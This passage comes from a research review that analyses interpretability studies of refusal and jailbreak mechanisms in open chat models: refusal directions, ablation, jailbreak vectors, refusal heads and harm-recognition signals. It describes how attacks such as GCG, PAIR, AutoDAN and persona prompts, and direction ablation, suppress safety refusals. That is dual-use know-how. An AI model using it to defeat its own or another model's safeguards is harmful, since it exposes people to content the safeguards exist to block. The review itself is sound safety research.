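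Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, and Joad and colleagues describe them as a single control knob. In their main experiment, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones, whichever direction they added. The results were so similar partly because they added the directions strongly enough that Gemma refused almost everything, which left little room for differences. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38% of benign prompts with several of the directions unrelated to safety, but 82% with the direction for unqualified professional advice. The curves of refusal rate against strength had similar shapes, but some directions had to be added at a much higher strength to have the same effect.

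The directions did change the reasons the model gave. Gemma's refusals all cited its own limitations with the direction from requests that treat it as a person. They all cited harm or ethics with a direction from general safety prompts.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a cause of this pattern. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active when the model refused than when it answered a benign prompt. The top-ranked features overlapped heavily across all 11 kinds, though some were specific to a few kinds, such as refusals of requests to transcribe audio. Steering with the ten highest-ranked features for each kind again raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

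The shared core is probably smaller than Joad and colleagues report. They took the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for each kind and counted 878 to 893 that appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But in their pairwise comparisons, some lists share only 731 to 787 features, and all 11 lists can't share more features than any two of them do. A list of 1,000 is also long for a network in which few features are active at once, so some of the shared features may have little to do with refusal.

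*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests more directly whether shared features matter most. It separates features common to all seven categories of harm it covers from features specific to some. Suppressing the common features reduced refusal more than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for the subject of the prompts by building 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's, which it shouldn't give out. Each had a near-identical counterpart that the model could answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the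 layer where they were most similar. That is much higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues found between safety refusals and other kinds, perhaps because matching removed differences in topic and wording. Choosing the most similar layer also raises the figures.

The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. Probes that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but probes trained on refusals for lack of knowledge were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to each kind emerged mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

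### A discrepancy in the ablation results

To find out whether different kinds of refusal depend on the same direction, Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions and counted how many refusals in a common test set turned into non-refusals. These are their headline results for five of the single directions and for one described as an even mix of all 11 kinds:

| Ablated direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
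| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most single directions had little effect, while the mixed direction removed most refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals share a core that no single kind of refusal captures well.

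Elsewhere, however, the same paper reports that ablating a "safety-derived direction" sharply reduced safety refusals. Gemma's refusal rate fell to 0% for hate speech, crimes and inappropriate topics, and to 11% for general safety prompts, but was still 34% to 45% for the four kinds unrelated to safety. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which ablating the direction from general safety prompts removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

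The appendix gives results for several other ways of choosing the prompts behind a direction, and these suggest an explanation:

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even mix of all 11 kinds, average of five runs | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Even mix, best run | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five runs | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
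| Short questions with clear refusals, best run | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Curated safety prompts from one dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The even mix removed only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. The headline figures for the mixed direction all come from other setups. The Qwen figure comes from the curated safety prompts, and the Llama and Gemma figures come from the best runs with short questions and clear refusals.

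The curated direction also behaves much like the unnamed safety direction. In Gemma, it removed 95.7% of refusals across the seven kinds related to safety and content policy, and 25.0% across the other four. Joad and colleagues most likely used the curated direction when they saw safety refusals drop sharply, and a different safety direction in the headline table. But they never say which direction they used, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

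A direction that does little under ablation may be a poor estimate of a common control, so its weakness isn't good evidence of a separate mechanism. Both safety directions come from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts in the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Joad and colleagues selected the curated prompts by the dataset's refusal labels and the others by how the tested model responded. That difference raised the share of Gemma's refusals that ablation removed from 1.8% to 75.8%. They also used one layer and token position for every direction in a given model, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched for the combination that worked best.

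The low Llama figures need particular caution. They cover 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused, but Llama itself had refused only 203 of them. Some of the apparent successes may be prompts that Llama would have answered anyway.

Even the best directions left some refusals in place. The curated direction removed 76% of non-safety refusals in Qwen, 53% in Llama and 25% in Gemma. The models therefore seem to differ in how far different kinds of refusal share a control, and Gemma's non-safety refusals depend least on the direction that governs its safety refusals.

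### How many directions does control require?

Two studies from 2026 differ on how many directions a researcher has to edit to control refusal reliably. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) started with one direction and added more until the extra directions stopped helping. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using three mathematical methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs of prompts. They counted an edit as successful only if the replies remained coherent.

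One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and the methods found different directions that worked about equally well. This supports both Arditi and colleagues' claim that one direction is enough and Wollschläger and colleagues' claim that there is more than one such direction. But when a system instruction told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions didn't control refusal reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of directions needed depends on the context of the refusal, which fits with the refusals that Joad and colleagues couldn't remove.

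In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that one direction wasn't enough to account for safety refusals in some newer models. Winninger trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then identified the directions along which its output changed fastest. Winninger removed one, three or five of these directions from Qwen 3 models and counted how many harmful requests the models answered with harmful information.

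Removing the ordinary difference in means raised this share to 80% in the 1.7B model and 51% in the 4B model, but only to 7% in the 8B model and 6% in the 14B model. With the new method, the share in the 8B model reached 20% after one direction was removed, 62% after three and 73% after five. In the 14B model, it reached only 19% after five. Removing random directions had no effect on the 8B or 14B model, so the gains did not come just from disturbing the activations.

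Size alone can't explain why the results differ, because Wang and colleagues also tested an 8B model. The Qwen 3 models write out long reasoning before they answer, but Winninger computed the directions from the last token of the prompt, before that reasoning begins. In the larger models, refusal may arise partly during the reasoning, when other directions could matter, but the study did not test this. Winninger also warns that the scores depend on the language model that judges the answers, and can change when its instructions do.

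The first direction affected refusal more than the additional ones did. Ablation was much less effective when Winninger left the first direction in place. Adding the first direction to harmless prompts caused refusals. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the 8B model write nonsense, and adding the third or fourth had no meaningful effect. This looks more like one main control with supporting components than five separate controls. The pattern may not be typical of new models, since Young (2026) compared older and newer open models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that removing refusal by editing directions had not become uniformly harder.

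### Different routes to a common control

On balance, the evidence suggests that a shared internal mechanism strongly controls safety refusals in open chat models. In many models, removing one well-chosen direction can suppress most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Other directions can also disable refusal, and some do so while leaving the first largely unchanged. Removing a single direction is not always enough, for example in Llama 2 with its system prompt and in the larger Qwen 3 models.

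Several other directions can also influence a shared refusal direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how activations changed when they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal and smaller ones that represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. Removing certain trigger words from harmful requests could reduce the signals along these smaller directions and bypass the refusal training.

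Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 3, and a plain harmful request brings the signal to 5. A role-play prompt might subtract 3 from the signal. A suffix might instead draw the model's attention away from the harmful words, so that the signal only reaches 2. Although these attacks weaken the signal in different ways, a defence that restored it would stop them both. A third attack might leave the signal at 5 and interfere with the later layers that turn it into a refusal, in which case the same defence would not help.

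## Do dissimilar jailbreaks change the model's activations in the same way?

Ball and colleagues compared the jailbreak vectors of many types of attack to see what jailbreak prompts do inside a model. The vectors pointed in similar directions, and a vector from one type could stop attacks of other types. They took this as a sign of a shared mechanism. But jailbreaks could produce much the same results even if they had nothing in common except that they work.

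### Comparing jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues first released the study in 2024 and published a longer version at the EACL conference in March 2026. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues' collection. The types included personas, fictional scenes, instructions not to use common refusal words, requests split into pieces, and GCG suffixes. The researchers left out encodings such as base64 and attacks that take several turns.

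The main experiments used four open chat models that jailbreaks often work on: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The longer version added three Llama models with stronger safety training, along with a 26th type of jailbreak that works on them.

A reader of Ball and Panickssery's *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024), a short summary of the study, noticed that adversarial suffixes worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B. The researchers had been reusing published suffixes. When they optimised a new one for each request, the success rate rose to 86%. The GCG results below use these new suffixes.

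For each model, Ball and colleagues kept the 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked best. They computed each type's jailbreak vector from 282 requests, using activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction.

In the 2024 version, Ball and colleagues also plotted the change in activations for each prompt separately. The changes formed a cluster for each type of jailbreak, which isn't surprising, because most types add the same text to every request. GCG prompts also clustered, even though each request has its own suffix, perhaps because the model represents all gibberish in a similar way. In the Vicuna models, related types lay near each other, such as the ones that restrict the style of the answer. These groupings are roughly how a person would sort the prompts by reading them.

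Despite the separate clusters, the jailbreak vectors were fairly similar. Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, and the average was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. In the 2024 version, most pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

Activations in language models tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated vectors can look alike. To test whether this explained the similarity between the jailbreak vectors, Ball and colleagues compared them with two other vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one from pairs of happy and sad statements. The jailbreak vectors were more similar to each other than to the Italian vector, and least similar to the happiness vector. These differences were smaller in MPT.

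### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

The steering experiment tested whether this similarity matters. For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues picked 20 successful prompts that they had not used to compute its vector. They subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn at every token position while the model ran. They scaled the vectors to the same length and tried a random vector of that length to check whether any disturbance would stop a jailbreak. They used a safety classifier and manual checks to determine which attacks still worked.

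In a separate test, they added the vectors while the models handled 70 plain harmful requests. The ranges in this table run from the lowest to the highest result among the jailbreak vectors:

| Model | Attacks still working after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector | Plain requests that got harmful answers after adding a jailbreak vector | After adding a random vector |
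| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0–1% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

The GCG vector stopped every attack in the three models where GCG worked well enough to test, even though the vector came from gibberish and most of the attacks were in ordinary English. Wei and colleagues proposed two categories of jailbreak, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and vectors from one category also worked against attacks from the other. Only two or three types of jailbreak worked often enough to test on each Llama model. On those models, subtracting a jailbreak vector left 0% to 18% of attacks working, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector.

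The effect is uneven within some pairs of jailbreak types, which the averages don't show. For example, one type asks for a Wikipedia article and another bans long words and punctuation. In MPT, subtracting the long-word vector left 10% of the Wikipedia attacks working, but subtracting the Wikipedia vector left 55% of the long-word attacks working. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, but such a large difference would be unexpected if all jailbreaks shared a single mechanism equally.

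The layer also mattered. In Qwen, subtracting jailbreak vectors at layer 4 left 63% to 74% of attacks working, barely better than the 77% for a random vector. The attacks may not yet change the activations in similar ways at that layer, or steering may work badly so early in the model, as previous research found.

Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen. Qwen was also the model on which almost no attack still worked, so steering may have done more than undo the jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests with a jailbreak vector subtracted, which would have helped show whether it did.

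The random vector is a fairly weak comparison too, because it sometimes stopped an attack by ruining the answer. For one type of jailbreak, it made Vicuna 13B produce only a line break.

### What a shared baseline would produce

Every jailbreak vector is an average activation minus the same baseline, b, the average for plain harmful requests that the models nearly always refuse. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages for two types of jailbreak, their vectors are m₁ − b and m₂ − b. Both contain −b, so they will tend to be similar even if m₁ and m₂ are unrelated.

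Suppose an activation has three numbers and the first represents refusal. Plain harmful requests have the average b = (1, 0, 0). Two unrelated jailbreaks have the averages m₁ = (0, 1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Then:

v₁ = m₁ − b = (−1, 1, 0)

v₂ = m₂ − b = (−1, 0, 1)

cos(v₁, v₂) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

This value is close to the similarity that Ball and colleagues found, and it doesn't depend on having only three numbers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles, so three unrelated points at the same distance from a common centre form a nearly equilateral triangle. From any corner, the directions to the other two are about 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

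If the jailbreak averages are k times as far from the centre as b, the expected cosine is 1 / (1 + k²). Values of k between about 0.7 and 1 give the study's full range of average cosines, from 0.49 to 0.66.

The steering result could arise in the same way. Subtracting the first jailbreak's vector from the second jailbreak's average gives:

m₂ − v₁ = (0, 0, 1) − (−1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1)

The first number is 1 again, so the refusal signal has returned, even though v₁ contains no information about the second jailbreak. This happens because subtracting a jailbreak vector always adds b, the average state of a model that is about to refuse.

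So both results could arise because every successful jailbreak moves the model out of the same refusing state, even if each does so differently. A defence that restores refusal would work either way, but a red team still wouldn't know how many weaknesses its prompts had found.

The two control vectors don't rule this out. The happiness vector has a different baseline, so it should be less similar to the jailbreak vectors on either explanation. The Italian vector shares the baseline, but the model still refuses most Italian requests, so on those requests it never left the refusing state. In the example, a failed jailbreak with the average (1, 1, 0) would have the vector (0, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0 with v₂. The Italian vector stood out less in MPT, the model on which Italian requests succeeded most often, at 22%.

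Biologists have run into a similar problem when they switch off genes in cells and compare each result with untreated cells. The difference between treated and untreated cells can be so much larger than the differences between treatments that unrelated treatments seem to have similar effects. *Diversity by Design* (2025) calls this control bias.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) computed two refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, using the same normal prompts as the baseline for both. To test for what it calls a "shared-anchor artifact", it trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of refused prompt without using the normal prompts, and the classifier separated them perfectly. A similar test on jailbreaks would probably show that the types are separable, since they cluster so clearly, but the separation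 could just reflect their wording.

### Better controls, and evidence for a shared mechanism

The best counterevidence is that adding a jailbreak vector makes a model answer plain harmful requests, so the vectors must capture something that breaks refusal, and not just the wording of the prompts. If subtracting the vectors worked only by disrupting the model, we would have no reason to expect that adding them would produce harmful answers.

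But a shared baseline would also produce this result. In the example, b + v₁ = (0, 1, 0), so adding the vector removes the refusal signal. The vectors also varied a lot in effectiveness. In Qwen, adding one of them produced harmful answers to 27% of requests, compared with 93% for the GCG vector.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used a better-matched comparison, subtracting the model's average activation on harmful requests it refused from its average on harmful requests it answered. Adding this vector made the model answer 20% to 70% of the requests it had refused, and subtracting it made the model refuse nearly all the requests it had answered. Since both groups were harmful, the vector can't simply represent the difference between harmful and harmless subjects. But it still represents the difference between refusing and answering, which any successful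 attack has to produce.

Harmless requests make a useful control because they share the baseline but are not jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues ran nearly this control when they computed a harmfulness vector by subtracting the average activations for harmless questions from those for matched harmful ones. The reverse of this vector, which points from plain harmful requests to harmless questions, was moderately similar to the jailbreak vectors in every main model except MPT. This suggests that a vector can resemble a jailbreak vector without coming from a jailbreak. Ball and colleagues instead interpret the similarity as a sign that jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful.

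They also removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, and the vectors stayed almost as similar to each other. But in every model except MPT, the vectors became much worse at stopping attacks. In Vicuna 13B, the share of attacks that still worked rose from 2% to 48%. Most of the similarity between the vectors therefore seems to come from something other than the part that restores refusal. This is another reason not to treat high cosine similarity as evidence of a shared mechanism.

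Failed jailbreaks would make an even better control, and Ball and colleagues' collection already includes some close matches. These are the success rates on Vicuna 13B:

| Jailbreak | Success rate | Closely matched version | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictates an unusual opening for the reply | 66% | Dictates a plain greeting | 8% |
| Forbids the usual words of refusal | 84% | Permits them | 5% |
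| Hides the request among other writing tasks | 79% | Cancels the other task | 7% |

For each jailbreak that works, a researcher could take the model's average activations and subtract the average for a matched version that fails. Each resulting vector would have its own baseline and leave out much of the wording that the two versions share. The vectors would still all include the loss of refusal, so the researcher could remove the refusal direction from each vector and check whether what is left of one still stops other attacks. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the jailbreaks work by a shared route.

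Changing the reference point would also help. *Diversity by Design* suggests comparing each treatment with the average of all treated cells instead of the untreated ones. For jailbreaks, this would mean subtracting the average over all types. The expected cosine between two vectors would then be −1 / (n − 1) for n unrelated types at equal distances from the centre, or about −0.08 for 13 types. Two types with a clearly positive cosine would share more than a starting point, though they might share only similar wording.

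Researchers sometimes compute each vector from a different half of the data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotions in a speech model and showed that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers. Splitting the data would help less here, because two halves of a set of plain harmful requests have almost the same average.

The closest thing to a comparison with failed jailbreaks comes from multi-turn attacks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts within each attack method, so the vectors did not all share the same baseline of plain requests. The resulting directions varied considerably between methods and models, and were less consistent than the directions for harmfulness. This suggests that some of the similarity Ball and colleagues found would disappear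 with a better baseline, although single-turn jailbreaks may behave differently.

### Refusal heads and affirmation heads

Circuit studies can avoid the problem with jailbreak vectors by looking at what individual parts of the model do. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied seven jailbreak methods on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. They conclude that all seven methods weaken the components that promote refusal and strengthen those that promote an affirmative answer, but their results are less uniform than this conclusion suggests.

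A model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, which it computes from the final residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each attention head directly adds to any token's score. He and colleagues chose one token typical of refusals and one typical of answers. For Llama 2 7B these were "Sorry" and "Sure", which gives each head this refusal score:

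refusal score = contribution to "Sorry" − contribution to "Sure"

In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 (the refusal head) stood out for promoting refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) for promoting an answer on harmless prompts. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. He et al. then measured both heads on the jailbreak prompts. In the table, 1 is the normal activity of the refusal head on plain harmful prompts, or of the affirmation head on harmless ones.

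| Prompts | Llama 2 7B: refusal head | Llama 2 7B: affirmation head | Vicuna 7B: refusal head | Vicuna 7B: affirmation head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN (evolved persona prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
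| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon (request hidden in code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR strongly activated the affirmation head but left the refusal head at its normal level. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer weakened the refusal head but barely affected the affirmation head. The other three methods changed both heads. A method's effect could also differ between models. ReNeLLM cut the refusal head's activity by more than half in Llama 2 7B but left it unchanged in Vicuna 7B.

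In all five models, every jailbreak method activated the affirmation head more than plain harmful prompts did, though sometimes only slightly. But in 8 of the 35 combinations of method and model, the refusal head stayed within 2% of its normal level.

The methods also differed in their effects on the MLP layers. In Llama 2 7B, four of them reduced the push towards refusal from layer 22, ReNeLLM most strongly, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer increased it.

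The GCG result differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, who found that the one suffix they tested in Qwen 1.8B sharply reduced the output of the main refusal heads. They chose those heads by their effect on the refusal direction instead of on particular words, which may explain some of the difference.

Some of the variation may come from timing. The table describes the model just before it starts to reply, but some jailbreaks lead it to refuse at first and then answer anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote its opening refusal and became less active as the harmful answer began. A jailbreak that seems not to affect the refusal head in the table might therefore weaken it later in the reply.

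He and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and applied them to the jailbreaks. In the first ten or so layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In Llama 2 7B, they classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception as harmless in every layer, but AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful by the last ones. Prompts that the probes scored as more harmless also tended to shift the two heads further towards an affirmative answer, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. The correlation is partly built into the method, because the researchers used directions from the probes to choose the tokens that identified the heads.

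The way He and colleagues chose the heads also makes agreement between methods less informative. A head that promotes words like "Sorry" will usually be less active when a model is about to say "Sure", whatever the prompt did earlier. The differences between methods are more informative, since nothing in the selection would produce them. He and colleagues didn't edit the heads to see whether the jailbreaks would then fail, so the heads may reflect the decision to answer without causing it. Their scores also count only a head's direct effect on the next token, not its effects through later layers.

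*NeuroBreak* (2025) adds some evidence of partial overlap. In a case study, a user compared how jailbreak methods affected individual neurons and found that some attack families shared a pathway, while rewritten instructions used a different one. This is one person's reading of the patterns, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Tracing paths through the model

To see whether jailbreaks differ in how they reach the final layers, a researcher has to trace the computation from the prompt onwards. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They trained transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features, much like a sparse autoencoder. They then drew a graph for each prompt, in which the nodes are features and the links are estimates of how strongly one feature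 influences another.

They used 30 pairs of prompts, each with a benign request and an attack, and compared the two graphs. One measure counted features that became much weaker under attack, which they call safety suppression. Another, called path rerouting, tracked the 20 strongest paths in the benign graph. The strength A of a path is the product of its link weights, and its rerouting score is:

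R = |A(attack) − A(benign)| / A(benign)

For example, if a path has link weights of 0.5 and 0.4 for the benign prompt, its strength is 0.2. If the second weight falls to 0.1 under attack, the strength becomes 0.05 and R is 0.75.

Attack success correlated with path rerouting (0.46, p = 0.01) but had no clear relationship with safety suppression. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around the model's safety features instead of suppressing them. That would conflict with the view that every jailbreak suppresses refusal.

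The evidence for this is thin. Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the researchers judged success from the first ten tokens of the reply. One of the four recorded replies breaks off at a point where the model could still have refused. The benign prompts were about harmless subjects, such as cooking, rather than the same harmful requests without the jailbreak, so some of the rerouting could come from the change of subject.

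The graphs covered at most the first ten layers, so they couldn't include the heads in layers 21 and 26 that He and colleagues identified. An attack might leave features in the early layers unchanged and still suppress refusal in later layers.

Wagle and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with 500 more pairs, but the benign and harmful prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics. Their graphs had almost no paths in common, and the rerouting score was zero for every pair. The researchers also tested whether the new features caused the four successful attacks by removing the three features that had increased most in each one. The model didn't go back to refusing in any of them, but the removed features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, so the test doesn't show whether the new features mattered.

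The study also can't compare attack families, because all 16 attacks that used personas, hypothetical framings or direct instructions to ignore the rules failed. The four that succeeded all moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one, so their rerouting may be similar only because they used the same technique.

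## Do attacks defeat harm recognition, refusal, or both?

A model may refuse a harmful request in two steps, first recognizing that the request is harmful and then refusing on that basis. Every successful jailbreak prevents the refusal, but some may leave harm recognition intact, so harm recognition is a better place to look for differences between attacks.

### Separating the two signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) began by removing the template tokens that follow a user's message. Chat models then refused harmful instructions much less often, so refusal seemed to form partly at these tokens, after the model had processed the whole request.

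The study compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. None of the instructions contained jailbreaks. The models correctly refused some harmful instructions and answered some harmless ones, but they also made mistakes, answering harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. The mistakes are the informative cases, because activations that track harmfulness should group them differently from activations that track refusal.

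For each kind of mistake, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activations lay closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful instructions lay near other harmful ones even when the model answered them. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused or answered. The researchers also checked nearby positions, but activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

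Zhao and colleagues point out that the model might instead misjudge these instructions by the time it reaches the end of the template, in which case both positions would represent harmfulness. They therefore computed a direction at each position and tested its effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the directions by refusal rates.

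Their solution was to append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word that normally signals refusal was now the correct answer for a harmless instruction. These were the typical results:

| Instruction | Edit to the activations | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
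| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. Editing the harmfulness direction changed the answer as a changed judgement would, but adding the refusal direction led to "No" in both cases, even when that meant calling a harmful instruction harmless.

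It is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may mainly produce words that express refusal. If so, a harmless instruction would get the answer "No" even if the model had come to see it as harmful, because the direction favours that word.

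*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also found a harm signal that doesn't depend on refusal, this time in diffusion language models, which write a reply by filling in masked text over several passes. Its classifier reads the activations at the reply's positions while they are all still masked. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. A classifier that only detected an approaching refusal would have given the opposite scores. The separation wasn't perfect, since a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917.

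### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then applied the same measurements to jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal was still high for some jailbreaks. They conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal directly, while the model still represents the request as harmful.

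Persuasion is the clearest example. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a prompt if the model's activations group it with harmful instructions. It flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for detecting unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. Qwen2 therefore still represented most of these prompts as harmful. It didn't do so for the other quarter, so a single attack family may work in more than one way.

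A much more drastic attack, fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions, also barely changed the models' internal harm signal for those instructions.

### Harmfulness drops that don't track success

A year earlier, Ball and colleagues studied harm recognition across many more types of jailbreak and reached a different conclusion. They measured how closely the activation at each token aligned with the harmfulness vector from their matched harmful and harmless questions.

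For a plain harmful request, the alignment rose steeply towards the end of the request and was still high when the model began its refusal. With a jailbreak, it was usually much lower at the end of the request. Ball and colleagues found this reduction for most of the effective jailbreaks, although the reduction was far smaller in MPT 7B than in Vicuna 13B.

The jailbreak types with the largest drops in harm recognition did not succeed most often, as they should have if jailbreaks worked mainly by hiding the harm. Two of the largest drops came from jailbreaks that hide the request among other writing tasks, but on Vicuna 13B one succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. On Qwen 1.5 14B, a persona attack that casts the model as an evil confidant succeeded on 96.9% of requests with a comparatively small drop. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes recognise the harm and still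 fail to refuse, for example because its training to follow instructions overrides refusal.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it averages the drop over successful prompts only, while the success rate covers all requests. A jailbreak that rarely works could still cause a large drop when it works. A fairer test would check whether successful prompts have larger drops than failed prompts of the same type.

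A bigger problem is that Ball and colleagues computed their direction at the marker that ends the user's instruction. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction there, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there track the model's response. Ball and colleagues' "harmfulness" signal may therefore be mostly a refusal signal, which nearly every successful jailbreak should lower. They knew of this possibility and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens. Their conclusions were similar, but the signal dropped less in every model except MPT.

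On this reading, the persona attack is even more puzzling, since it nearly always defeated Qwen without lowering the refusal signal very much.

### Three attacks on two axes

Chua and colleagues measured both signals at the positions that Zhao and colleagues recommend. They ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the successful prompts by their harmfulness signal at the end of the request and their refusal signal just before the reply. They then took similar measurements during the reply. These are the results from layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are well separated:

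| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAN (persona framing) | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

The model's internal representations of CodeAttack prompts lay close to those of benign prompts, as they would if the model had not recognized the harm. Probes by He and colleagues gave a similar result for CodeChameleon, which also hides requests in code.

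PAIR's results differed from those of the other attacks. Its prompts registered as even less harmful than benign prompts, which Chua and colleagues attribute to PAIR's rewrites resembling educational questions. The refusal signal was nevertheless active, but the model still answered.

This conflicts with one of the main contributions Chua and colleagues list, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Their abstract is more accurate because it mentions suppression of either direction. PAIR can't be an example of suppressed refusal if its refusal signal was active. In Llama 2 7B, He and colleagues also found that PAIR activated the affirmation head without weakening the refusal head.

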